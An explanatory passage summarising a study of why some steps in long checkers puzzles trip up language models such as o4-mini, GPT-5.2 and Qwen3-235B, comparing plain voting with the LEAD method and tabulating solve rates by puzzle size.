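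In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that a few steps in the checkers puzzle are much harder for language models than the rest. They gave several models the optimal strategy and tested each step separately. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at any step. In the checkers puzzle, most steps had almost no errors, but o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few steps once there were twelve checkers of each colour. GPT-5.2 had the same problem with 15 of each colour. Checkers can't move backwards, so the player can't simply undo a wrong move.

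The LEAD method gives the model a little more context when a step seems difficult. It first prompts the model for the next move as many times as there are checkers of one colour. If all the answers agree, the system accepts the move. Otherwise, it prompts the model to write out the next eight steps, starting both from the current position and from the one before. A wrong move may lead to an obvious contradiction a few steps later, which gives the model a chance to correct the move. Starting one position earlier also means that the difficult move is no longer the first one the model generates. The system then uses these longer answers to vote on the current move until one candidate leads by three votes.

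The table shows the share of puzzles solved in 50 runs. The voting method also prompts for one step at a time and requires a lead of three votes.

| Model | Checkers of each colour | Moves | Voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| | 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| | 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| | 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
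| | 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| | 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 224 | 100% | 84% |
| | 15 | 255 | 94% | 96% |
| | 16 | 288 | 0% | 60% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved almost every puzzle with 16 checkers of each colour but none with 15. A hard step that occurs only in the 15-checker puzzle can explain this, whereas a general decline with length can't. A test that skipped size 15 would have missed the failure.

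LEAD did better in most cases. However, writing eight steps at once made o4-mini slightly less accurate on easy moves, and Qwen3-235B did worse with LEAD than with voting at size 14. The first check also fails if the model makes the same mistake every time, because the system then accepts the unanimous answer. Pushkin and Abbé did not include the filter for suspicious answers in their voting method, and say it is unclear how much it would help with consistent errors.

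The hard steps differed considerably between models, which suggests that votes from several models could help where repeated votes from one do not. To decide which remedy to try, a developer can take a few solved cases and run each step many times separately. If the errors are rare and spread evenly, a larger voting lead should be enough. If they are concentrated on a few steps, those steps need a second model, more context or an ordinary program.
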